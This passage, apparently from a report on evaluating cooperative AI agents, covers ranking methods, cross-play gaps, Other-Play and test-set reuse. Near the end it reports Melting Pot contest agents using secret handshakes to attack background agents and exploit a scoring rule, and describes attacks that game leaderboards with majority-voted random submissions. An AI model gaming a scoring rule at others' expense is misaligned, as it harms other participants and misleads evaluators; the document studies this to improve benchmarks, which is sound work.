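Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that Nash averaging can also base its ranking on a small part of a test. With eight agents and 54 Atari games, it gave all the weight to four games, and four agents tied for first place. After they added human scores and a random agent, it again gave all the weight to four games, three of them new. In AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first in seven, but Nash averaging put most of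 the weight on the eighth and tied GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-turbo.

The method also requires scores on a common scale. Without rescaling, it would have put all the weight on the Atari game Skiing, in which scores are large negative numbers. For tests with partners, best-response normalisation can provide a common scale, but errors in the estimated best responses then affect the weights as well.

### Ranking agents by votes

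Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each test item as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. When the test item is a partner, its ranking depends only on which agents earned more with that partner, so researchers would not need to estimate a best response. Some voting rules guarantee that near-copies of an agent do not affect the order of the others. Copies of a test item still count as extra votes, which lets researchers give more weight to common types of partner.

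On the Atari data, nine voting rules agreed on the best agent and differed only in where they placed one of the other seven. Lanctot and colleagues also used 31,049 games between people of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and shifting alliances. They treated each game as a vote, ranked the players using most of the games, and tried to predict the results of the rest. Some voting rules predicted them better than Elo, and one did worse.

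The disadvantage is that votes don't reflect the size of a difference. P and Q would tie with one vote each. If a third partner earned a normalised score of 0.50 with P and 0.51 with Q, Q would win by two votes to one, although P would have the higher mean (0.67 against 0.54).

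## What a drop in score with new partners shows

Agents often score lower with new partners than with their training partners, but the size of the drop does not show its cause. In supervised learning, a single program can usually do well on both the training and the test photographs. If it does much worse on the test photographs, the cause is either overfitting, meaning it has learned peculiarities of the training photographs, or distribution shift.

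With partners, the habit that made an agent successful in training can make it fail in the test. A car that has learned to keep left will do badly among cars that keep right, however well it drives. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, distinguish three possible causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play, in which an agent plays with agents from other training runs:

- Training was unstable or ended with a mediocre strategy.
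- The new partner creates situations that the agent never met in training, and the agent does not know what to do in them.
- The agents follow incompatible conventions.

Poor training can affect any learning agent, and unfamiliar situations are like the unfamiliar photographs in a supervised learning test. Conventions are a separate problem, because two agents' conventions can conflict even if both agents are well trained and have met every situation that arises.

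### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues invented the Button Game to show that unfamiliar situations alone can produce what looks like a failure to coordinate. In this game, unlike the earlier one with red and blue buttons, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* if the pet is a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 if it is a dog. Bob sees only the bulb and guesses the pet. The players earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, so Bob can be right every time, whichever button Alice presses.

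The researchers trained ten pairs of agents separately. Each pair did well in self-play, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. Another Bob, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, got a perfect score with all the other Alices. The task had no convention for partners to agree on, so the ten original Bobs failed only because they had seen too few bulbs.

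*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes an older game that looks similar but does require a convention. Alice again sees a cat or a dog, but she can only switch a light on or off, or give up 3 points to show Bob the pet. Either player can also end the game and receive 1 point. Some pairs learn that "on" means cat and others that "on" means dog, and both kinds earn 10 points every time. If an Alice from one kind meets a Bob from the other, Bob is always wrong and they lose 10 points. More practice with the light would not help, since both agents already know both of its states. Strangers do best if Alice shows Bob the pet, for a total of 7 points.

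### New starting states in Overcooked

To find out which cause matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained two groups of ten agents in each of the game's five standard kitchens. The first group trained by ordinary self-play, and the second by self-play with added starting states. Ten times during training, the researchers had the agents in the second group play with one another, saved every tenth state of these games, and then trained each agent in self-play starting from randomly chosen saved states. Both groups trained for the same number of steps.

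The table gives average scores over 500 episodes per pairing. The gaps are the published ones, which can differ by a point from the differences between the rounded scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
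| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The added states nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they more than doubled cross-play scores, and no pairing still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes mostly from unfamiliar states and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

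The results support this conclusion better in some kitchens than in others. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap, so researchers cannot use cross-play there to identify methods that work well with unfamiliar partners. Unfamiliar states explain nearly all of the gap in Forced Coordination, but they leave unexplained 60% of the gap in Coordination Ring and 42% of the gap in Counter Circuit. Wang and colleagues used the last two kitchens to compare rankings from artificial partners with rankings from people.

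The remaining gaps could be due to conventions, or to states that the saved games did not cover. Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies. They attribute the resulting failures to unfamiliar states, but two good strategies that work badly together also fit the definition of incompatible conventions. Training quality may matter as well, because the added starting states also improved self-play. The average self-play score in this kitchen rose from 214 to 269 because some agents found faster strategies worth around 300 points.

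The added states also came from games among the same ten agents that later played together in the test. The agents never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention that way. Still, each agent practised in situations that its future test partners had helped to create, much as if a program could study the test photographs without their labels. Testing with agents from separate runs would have been stricter.

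*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that conventions also form in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues trained agents by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, then placed each agent just below a pot in the Counter Circuit kitchen, holding an onion. Some agents preferred to move left and others to turn to the pot. Zhang and colleagues call these distinct conventions, but this difference alone does not show that the agents would get in each other's way.

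Their second experiment is more informative. Two agents in a grid earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with the goals in many different places did well when the goals were in new places, as long as the partner was familiar, but did worse with a new partner. Unfamiliar layouts therefore do not explain the drop. Agents trained with a varied group of partners, also in varied places, earned about twice as much as the self-play agents when both the partner and the places were new.

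Changing a single training setting can also shrink the gap in Overcooked. Many training methods give an agent a small *entropy bonus* for keeping its choices random, so that it does not settle on one strategy too early. The earlier Overcooked work that Forkel and colleagues know of set this bonus to at most 0.1. They raised it as far as 0.5, and during testing they had each agent take its most probable action. Self-play and cross-play scores moved close together. This result does not show which cause was responsible, because random choices lead an agent into more states and also make it harder for a pair to establish an arbitrary convention.

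Gessler and colleagues are right that a good cross-play score in Overcooked is weak evidence that a method can deal with conventions. The game may still be a useful test of whether an agent copes with unusual teammates. A person who leaves plates on odd counters is a problem for the agent even if no convention is involved. Gessler and colleagues observed that trained agents made no progress in such cases, even in the simplest kitchen.

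OvercookedV2, a replacement for the original game, has six new test kitchens in which one cook knows the recipe and the other has to find it out. Adding starting states raised the average cross-play score from 36 to 112 in one of these kitchens. In the other five, the average stayed between −55 and 60, although the same agents averaged between 137 and 192 in self-play. Videos show one cook placing an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, which a cook from another training run cannot interpret.

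### Why more training partners may not help

Suppose that the partner in the ten-round matching game always presses the same colour, which is equally likely to be red or blue. Take an agent that ignores what its partner does and presses red with probability q in some round. Its chance of a match in that round is

½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½

This is one half for every value of q, so the agent can expect 5 points over ten rounds. An agent that guesses once and then copies its partner's last choice can miss only in the first round, so it can expect 9.5 points. No agent can do better on average, because nothing reveals the partner's colour before the first round.

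Suppose a developer trains an agent that cannot react to its partner. If all its training partners press red, it will learn to press red and earn 10 points in training, but it will average only 5 in a test where half the partners press blue. If the developer adds blue pressers until they make up half of the training partners, the training score falls to 5 and the test score stays at 5. The gap has disappeared, but the agent is no better with strangers, and adding more training partners would not improve it.

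More training data usually helps an image classifier because the new photographs carry more information about the correct labels. It doesn't help when identical photographs are labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, because no program can then be right more than half the time without further information. An agent gets that information from its partner's behaviour during the game, so it must be able to observe this behaviour and respond to it.

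The closest counterpart in supervised learning is *few-shot learning*, in which a model receives a few labelled examples of a new task before it has to answer. The first round of the matching game serves as one labelled example. However, an agent has to collect its examples while it is already being scored, whereas researchers give a few-shot classifier its examples beforehand.

Collecting examples lowers the score more in a signalling game from Ni and colleagues. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of the letters A to D. Bob gains a point for guessing the number correctly, loses one for guessing wrong, and scores 0 if he declines to guess. He learns the number after every round. Suppose Alice always sends a letter, with a different letter for each number, and all 24 such codes are equally likely. If a Bob without memory guessed, he would be right one time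 in four and lose half a point per round on average, so he should never guess, which gives him a score of 0. A Bob who remembers can decline to guess the first time he sees each of three letters, work out the fourth by elimination, and guess correctly in all the other rounds, for an expected score of about 13.

An agent with a memory will not necessarily learn to use it. Ni and colleagues trained single Bobs with pools of Alices of different sizes. A single Bob did about as well as their own method when the pool was small, but fell behind when it was larger. Their method infers what a partner intends and then picks a policy specialised for that kind of partner. They explain that training tends to get stuck on a policy that treats all partners alike, because such a policy is easier to learn than one that adapts. Jing and colleagues tested in-context learners that also had a record of past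 play, and these hardly adapted to their teammates.

These calculations assume that the partner sticks to its habit. If both players try to adapt, the task is harder because each one's habit changes while the other is learning it.

### How Other-Play avoids arbitrary conventions

An agent can also avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess, rather than learn the stranger's convention during the game. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so agents from two different training runs choose the same one only a ninth of the time and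 average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one with a unique value, so agents that avoid arbitrary choices would both pull it and earn 0.9 points every time.

Other-Play finds this solution by changing what the agent maximises during training. Hu and colleagues start from the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of renaming its actions and states that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways to shuffle the nine equal levers. For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, Other-Play maximises

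E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the pair's expected return, φ is a symmetry drawn at random, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the renaming. If both policies pull the first lever, the renaming moves the partner to a random one of the nine levers and the expected return is 0.11. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so it still returns 0.9. In practice, the researchers use ordinary self-play but show each agent its own randomly renamed version of the game in every episode.

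Hu and colleagues used the lever game to introduce zero-shot coordination in the strict sense. They imagine several firms building self-driving cars independently. The firms can agree on a training method but not on the policies it produces, so they must choose a method that lets their cars coordinate the first time they meet. Each car needs to coordinate only with cars that other firms also designed to work with unfamiliar partners, not with every possible driver.

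The researchers then tried Other-Play on Hanabi, where the five colours are interchangeable. An existing self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play between 12 agents with different seeds and network designs. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play average to 15.32 and barely changed the self-play average. Adding it to a stronger version of the self-play method raised the cross-play average from 17.65 to 22.07.

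Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks of cards, but with a different person for each deck. The Other-Play agent scored higher with 15 of the decks and lower with three. The self-play agent did badly with people even though it had a fairly good cross-play score, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed.

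Other-Play resembles *data augmentation*, in which developers add altered copies of training photographs, such as mirror images. A mirrored strawberry is still a strawberry, so the label stays the same and the program learns to ignore the difference. Hu and colleagues similarly compare Other-Play to training an object detector to ignore the camera angle. But unlike mirroring a photograph, Other-Play can change which answer is best. In the lever game, the agents give up a tenth of a point to make a choice that strangers can also make.

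### What Other-Play takes for granted

A developer who uses data augmentation has to know which changes keep the label correct, because mirroring the letter b, for example, turns it into a d. Similarly, Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is easy to write for Hanabi's colours but harder for a kitchen. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues had to choose the symmetries for each kitchen separately, and they let Other-Play swap recipe ingredients. In one kitchen, Demo Cook Simple, this raised the cross-play average only from 36 to 47.

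In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) got a score of 116.8 from Other-Play in the same kitchen. They attribute the improvement over Gessler and colleagues' result to how the agents see the game. Gessler and colleagues had placed each cook's limited view on a map of the whole kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues centred the view on the cook instead, and found that agents given the map developed further conventions tied to fixed positions, which swapping ingredients could not remove. But ordinary self-play agents scored 104.2 in their version, so most of the improvement over the earlier experiment did not come from Other-Play.

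Some methods try to work without a list of symmetries. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) extends Other-Play by learning the symmetries, in games where sending messages reduces the agents' reward. Forkel and colleagues use only the entropy bonus. They prove that in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and barely lowered the self-play score. With four players, the cross-play average rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

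The entropy bonus can also remove the gap by making all the agents play worse. If Alice loses 8 points instead of 3 for showing the pet in the cat-and-dog game, showing it still earns 2 points and is the best choice for strangers. But when the bonus is large enough to remove the conventions, Bob guesses so randomly that Alice does better by ending the game for 1 point. In another game, Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents could not learn effectively.

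Even with the right symmetries, Other-Play may have several equally good solutions that are incompatible with each other. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give an example with two identical levers and two rounds. A match earns a point and a mismatch loses one, and after the first round each player sees which lever the other pulled. In the first round, both players can only guess. If they happen to match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each plan earns half a point on average. If one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round is always followed by a mismatch, and the average falls to minus half a point. Other-Play provides no basis for choosing between the plans, because both score equally well under every renaming.

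The designers could agree on a rule for breaking such ties, and Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with such a rule is the best solution to a formal version of the problem. But they regard this result as a flaw in the formal version, because an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is itself a convention agreed in advance. They suggest that designers should be able to share general ideas, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledge that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is unclear.

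In some games, removing the conventions leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi and colleagues devised a game in which two players can point at cards for seven steps and then have to pick the same one of five cards. Ordinary self-play agents always matched in self-play but did no better than chance in cross-play. Other-Play agents were at chance in both, so their scores showed no gap even though they had failed to coordinate. When the researchers also let each agent see where its partner was looking, and trained it to look at the same card, agents matched 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. Solving the game therefore required information from within it, as in the matching game.

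Other-Play assumes that the partner has reasoned in the same way. An agent that pulls the 0.9-point lever scores nothing with a self-play agent, which always pulls one of the other nine. It would do better with such partners by picking one of those nine at random, which would score 0.11 on average. People also bring habits, and may choose the first lever in the row because it comes first. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave such cues out of the problem. If a car will join traffic that already keeps left, treating left and right as interchangeable would discard what its designers know about which side other drivers use.

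## What repeated use does to a test set

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for a single model finished before the test. On a popular benchmark, researchers test many models on the same examples and use the results to decide what to build next. The best test score can then be too high, either because the top model was lucky or because its developers learned something about the test examples from earlier scores.

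### Lucky models and leaked answers

Suppose researchers choose k models before they test any of them. The probability that at least one test error strays far from the true error is no more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate models. To keep this sum at 5%, each model may contribute 5%/k. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of

ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

With 10,000 test examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. For k models and n examples, it grows like √(log(k)/n), which is slow enough that a large test set can be used to evaluate a great many models.

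The error can grow much faster if researchers choose each model in light of earlier scores (*adaptive* reuse). In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note that a simple adaptive strategy can distort the results by as much as √(k/n). With k = 1,000 models and n = 10,000 examples, that is 0.32, or 32 percentage points. The formula describes how the error grows, but its exact size depends on the strategy.

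Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers came from coin flips, so no model can expect to get more than half of them right. A developer submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Most score within a percentage point of 50%, and the best gets about 51.6%. The developer then keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and takes their majority vote on each question. These lists average about 50.4% on the test, but their majority vote scores about 57%. With 4,000 random lists, the vote would score about 64%, so four times as many submissions roughly double its margin above 50%. The developer never saw a correct answer, but each score revealed a little about which answers were correct. On new questions, the vote would still be right only half the time.

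### Revealing less about the test

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that the danger depends on how much information the feedback contains. If all the feedback fits into b bits, it can take at most 2ᵇ different forms, so a developer with a fixed way of reacting can arrive at no more than 2ᵇ final models. In principle, someone could list all these models before the test, so the formula for models chosen in advance applies, with 2ᵇ in place of k.

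An exact score on 10,000 examples takes about 13 bits to report, so 1,000 exact scores take about 13,000 bits. The margin is then 68 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. If the developer learns only whether each model reached a given score, the feedback takes 1,000 bits and the margin falls to 19 points.

Dwork and colleagues used this idea and others to design a *reusable holdout*. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can reach the held-out data only through a program that compares each model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, and the program returns a score with random noise added. The number of models it can check safely grows exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit stays within a limit proportional to n². Large neural networks often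 get nearly all their training examples right, so they could use up this limit quickly.

A leaderboard can reveal even less, because it mainly needs to show which model is best. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that displays a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount. In the coin-flip example, if a list had to score 2 points above 50% to appear, probably none of the 1,000 random lists would change the display, so the developer could not tell which lists to keep. If 10 of 1,000 submissions do set a record, and the leaderboard rounds their scores to whole percentage points, the feedback fits into about 150 bits and the margin of error is about 7 points.

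Hardt (2017, *Climbing a shaky ladder*) gives the Ladder's error as roughly 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test examples, and lowers it to 1/n^0.4 with a randomised version. For 10,000 examples, the errors are about 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

### Why image benchmarks lasted

ImageNet's users had no such protection, since many tuned their models on the same validation images they used to report results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated how much damage this reuse had done. They closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and ran existing models on the new images.

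Accuracy on the new test sets was 3% to 15% lower for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each percentage point that a model had gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If adaptive reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which means that even a careful attempt to repeat the same procedure had produced some distribution shift.

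Other studies have reached similar conclusions. Mania and colleagues mention a new test set for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, whose makers observed no overfitting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite an analysis of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards.

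Mania and colleagues offer an explanation based on the similarity between models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images on average, whereas models with the same accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on 62%. If the test set happens to contain many images that suit one model, it will also suit a similar model, so testing the second adds little chance of a new lucky result. For models chosen in advance, they calculate that 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, or roughly four times as many models if the calculation includes their similarity.

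Blum and Hardt suggested another reason, summarised by Allouah and Duchi: researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best behave as if they were using the Ladder, even when the leaderboard shows every score. Mania and colleagues think several such explanations probably apply together.

### Evidence from 2026

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. They picked the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score, then compared their test scores.

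On CIFAR-10, using the test data to choose a version of each model raised the average accuracy of the eight kinds of model by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points. Both selection rules picked the same version in 48% of the runs. The increase was 1.0 to 1.6 points on a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, which had about 4,000 examples in total, compared with 60,000 for CIFAR-10. The models' ranking stayed the same on three of the five tasks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapped places.

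Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they say so openly. The evidence supports this only for comparisons in which every model is tuned that way, because a model tuned on the test set has an advantage over one that was not. The evidence also covers only a mild kind of reuse. Fregonara and colleagues drew the 30 settings at random instead of choosing each one in light of earlier results, so their experiment resembles testing models chosen in advance. They acknowledge that more adaptive searches might do more harm, and that their experiment does not reproduce years of reuse by many research groups.

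Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's protection can weaken when a benchmark has several criteria. Few submissions set a record on a single score, but with ten tasks, a submission can be the best at one of them, or the best under some weighting of them, without having the highest average. Each such success provides more feedback. The researchers prove that, for any fixed number of criteria, the number of test examples needed grows with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the test needs on the order of √k examples. Going from a thousand to a million submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

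They also attacked four collections of tasks for language models, using a method much like the vote in the coin-flip example. They submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard showed an overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, it showed a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In 49% of trials with the overall score and 95% with the task scores, the combined rule came first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions.

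The attackers were trying to mislead the leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But ImageNet's good record, where researchers competed on one main score, is weaker evidence about benchmarks with many scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book on benchmarks, Moritz Hardt also writes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era do not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. As an example, he describes a different weakness, in which adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the best ones.

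### Reusing a small pool of partners

Tests with partners usually have far fewer independent items than tests with photographs. The table applies the formula for models chosen in advance to 10,000 images and to 20 partners, the number in most of ZSC-Eval's kitchens. The calculation assumes that the partners are independent draws and that scores lie between 0 and 1.

| Models or agents tested | Margin with 10,000 images | Margin with 20 partners |
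|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.014 | ±0.30 |
| 10 | ±0.017 | ±0.39 |
| 100 | ±0.020 | ±0.46 |
| 1,000 | ±0.023 | ±0.51 |

Reuse widens both margins by the same proportion, but the margin for partners was already large. In the adaptive case, √(k/n) reaches 1 after only 20 agents, and any score is then consistent with the formula.

These are worst cases. For a more typical example, suppose a developer has 100 versions of an agent that would all average 0.60 across the population of partners, and each version's scores vary between partners with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 20 partners, the average has a standard error of about 0.056. If the versions' luck were independent, the best version would score about 0.74. On 10,000 images, the best of 100 equally good classifiers would gain at most about 1.3 percentage points by chance. Versions of one agent probably resemble each other, as the ImageNet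 models do, so they would share much of their luck and the real inflation would be smaller.

Developers can also learn more from a test partner than from a test photograph, which has only one label. A partner responds to every situation, and a developer who has a copy can practise with it for millions of episodes. Melting Pot's rules forbid this, but its published background agents make it possible. Such practice does not guarantee a good score, since Melting Pot's exploiters, which were trained directly on the test scenarios, sometimes did badly.

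Keeping the partner's code secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent has to observe its partner's actions to play with it. A developer who can record those actions could train an imitation of the partner, much as Dizdarević and colleagues imitated human Hanabi players, and have the agent practise with it. An agent can fairly learn its partner's habits during an episode, and the test is often meant to measure this. The test loses its value when the developer builds those habits into the next version of the agent.

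### The Melting Pot contest of 2023

The organisers of a public contest dealt with some of these problems by hiding test scenarios from the entrants as well as from their agents. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. More than 600 people in over 100 teams built agents for four Melting Pot games: Clean Up, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a berry-planting game called Allelopathic Harvest, and Territory: Rooms, in which players claim walls for points and can remove one another from the game.

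The entrants received 22 public scenarios, including the code of the background agents, and could use them however they wished. The organisers also made 51 hidden scenarios using the same design process. These differed, for example, in how many background agents took part and whether those agents returned favours or followed a convention. Teams submitted their agents as programs, which ran on the contest's computers. A score above 1 meant an entry had beaten the best of the methods tested in Melting Pot 2.0.

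| Phase | Scenarios | What the teams learned about them | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Code, descriptions and scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden | Scores only, for ten days | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | Nothing before choosing their entries | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The final test was therefore not completely new. Teams had been able to adjust their agents using scores from 12 of its 51 scenarios, but they got no feedback on the other 39 until the end. Each team could also enter up to three agents in the final, and only the best result counted, so the test itself was used, to a small extent, to select agents.

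Trivedi and colleagues report no correlation between the development and final results, so it is unclear how well the first predicted the second. In each phase, eight teams beat the baseline, but the paper does not say whether they were the same eight. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. If so, even a strong correlation would show only that agents could handle new partners of a familiar kind, not very different ones.

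The winning team wrote a set of rules for each game instead of training agents, and refined the rules by watching how they did in various scenarios. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots at the walls as a secret handshake. Any neighbour that did not perform it had to be a background agent, so the team's agents attacked it when they could. In Clean Up, another team's agents spent the first 30 steps lining up by the river. They counted their teammates and divided the work, with one cleaning, one cleaning when necessary and the others eating apples.

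The handshakes got around Melting Pot's penalty for a fixed division of labour, because identical agents could recognise each other and take on different roles after the episode started. In one episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents removed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

These strategies took advantage of the scoring rule, which counted only the focal agents' points, and did not depend on knowing the hidden partners. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background agents with low returns, and that this was worse for hand-written rules than for trained agents. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others, but still ranked highly because scores were averaged over all the games. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked the teams by their results in each game and used several measures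 of how the whole group fared. Developers can still tailor an agent to the score when hidden partners keep them from tailoring it to those partners.

### Validation partners, servers and fresh partners

The simplest protection is a separate group of validation partners. Developers use it to choose between versions of their agent and meet the test partners only once, at the end. JaxAHT had such a group, and the contest's public scenarios served the same purpose. But this divides an already small pool. With 24 independent partners, Hoeffding's margin for one agent is 0.28. If 12 of them become validation partners, the margin for the other 12 is 0.39. The two groups also need to be different enough, because a validation partner nearly identical to a test partner gives developers much the same information as the test partner would.

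A server can keep the test partners secret, as in the contest and the Hanabi challenge. This works best if developers receive only a score and no recordings of the games. The organisers can also limit the number of submissions, as the contest did with two per day in its development phase, or publish only clear improvements, as the Ladder does. But the Ladder was designed for large test sets. For 20 partners, 1/n^0.4 is 0.30, so even the improved version gives only a weak guarantee. Separate scores for each game or partner help developers find weaknesses, but they are also the kind of detailed feedback that Allouah and Duchi warn about.

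Organisers can also replace the test items regularly. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends competitions partly because they provide a continual source of new tasks. New partners may be easier to make than new photographs with reliable labels. In ZSC-Eval, for example, once researchers have listed the events in a game, they can draw new combinations of rewards and train new partners with little extra human work. They would need to retest older agents with the same new partners, which is possible if the trained agents have been kept.

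New partners from the same generator still share its limits. Developers can build the behavior it typically produces into their training, and HSP's training partners already resemble ZSC-Eval's test partners in this way. Evaluators can instead make new test items that target the weaknesses of the current best models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress with such *dynamic benchmarks* can stall after a few rounds.

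Researchers could measure how much reuse has distorted a partner test by following Recht and colleagues. They would build a second pool of partners by the original procedure, run existing agents with both pools and compare the rankings. The new partners might simply be harder, so researchers would also need to estimate the best response to each one and check whether scores fell most for the agents whose developers had used the old pool most.

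The Melting Pot contest had much of what such a study requires, because its organisers built new scenarios by the old process and used them to test agents that teams had developed on the public scenarios. But they published no comparison of the agents' rankings on the public and new scenarios. The change in ranking between the first Melting Pot and Melting Pot 2.0 can't substitute for that comparison, because the scenarios and the training methods both changed.

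## Partners that respond, learn and change after deployment

A new pool of test partners can reveal whether developers have tailored their agents to the old one. But researchers usually save the partners in a new pool and keep them fixed, whereas the partners an agent meets after deployment may change because of it. The table distinguishes four kinds of partner, with examples from the ten-round matching game, in which two players earn a point whenever they press the same colour.

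| Partner | Example | Can a frozen pool represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent | Always presses red | Yes, even as a recording |
| Reacts by a fixed rule | Presses red, but switches to blue for good if the agent presses blue twice in a row | Yes, as a program |
| Learns during the encounter | Estimates which colour the agent prefers and presses that colour | Yes, as a program that starts afresh with each agent |
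| Belongs to a population that changes because of the agent | People who take up blue because agents that press blue have become common | No |

A frozen pool can include a partner that learns, because the partner's starting point and learning method can stay the same even though its behaviour changes during the encounter. Researchers have to reset the partner before each test. Otherwise, the second agent would meet a partner that had already learned from the first, and scores would depend on the order of testing. Resetting does not help with a changing population, because the partners that exist next year depend on which agent people use this year.

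### When both players adapt

An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner's last choice scores 9.5 points on average with a partner who always presses the same colour. With an identical agent, it averages 5. Half the time, the two agents match in the first round, keep pressing the same colour and earn all 10 points. The rest of the time, one starts with red and the other with blue, and because each copies the other, they swap colours in every round and never match.

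Some randomness solves the problem. Suppose an agent keeps its colour after a match but switches with probability one half after a mismatch. Each mismatch then has an even chance of being the last. The expected number of mismatches in ten rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024, or almost 1, so the expected score is about 9 points.

| Agent | Partner who never changes colour | Strict copier | Randomised copier |
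|---|---|---|---|
| Strict copier | 9.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Randomised copier | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The strict copier would rank first in a test with partners who never change colour, although it does much worse with another agent like itself. Melting Pot's universalisation mode, which puts a copy of one agent in every position, would expose this weakness. But copies are only one kind of adaptive partner, so a test would also need partners that learn in other ways and at other speeds.

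### Following a change of strategy

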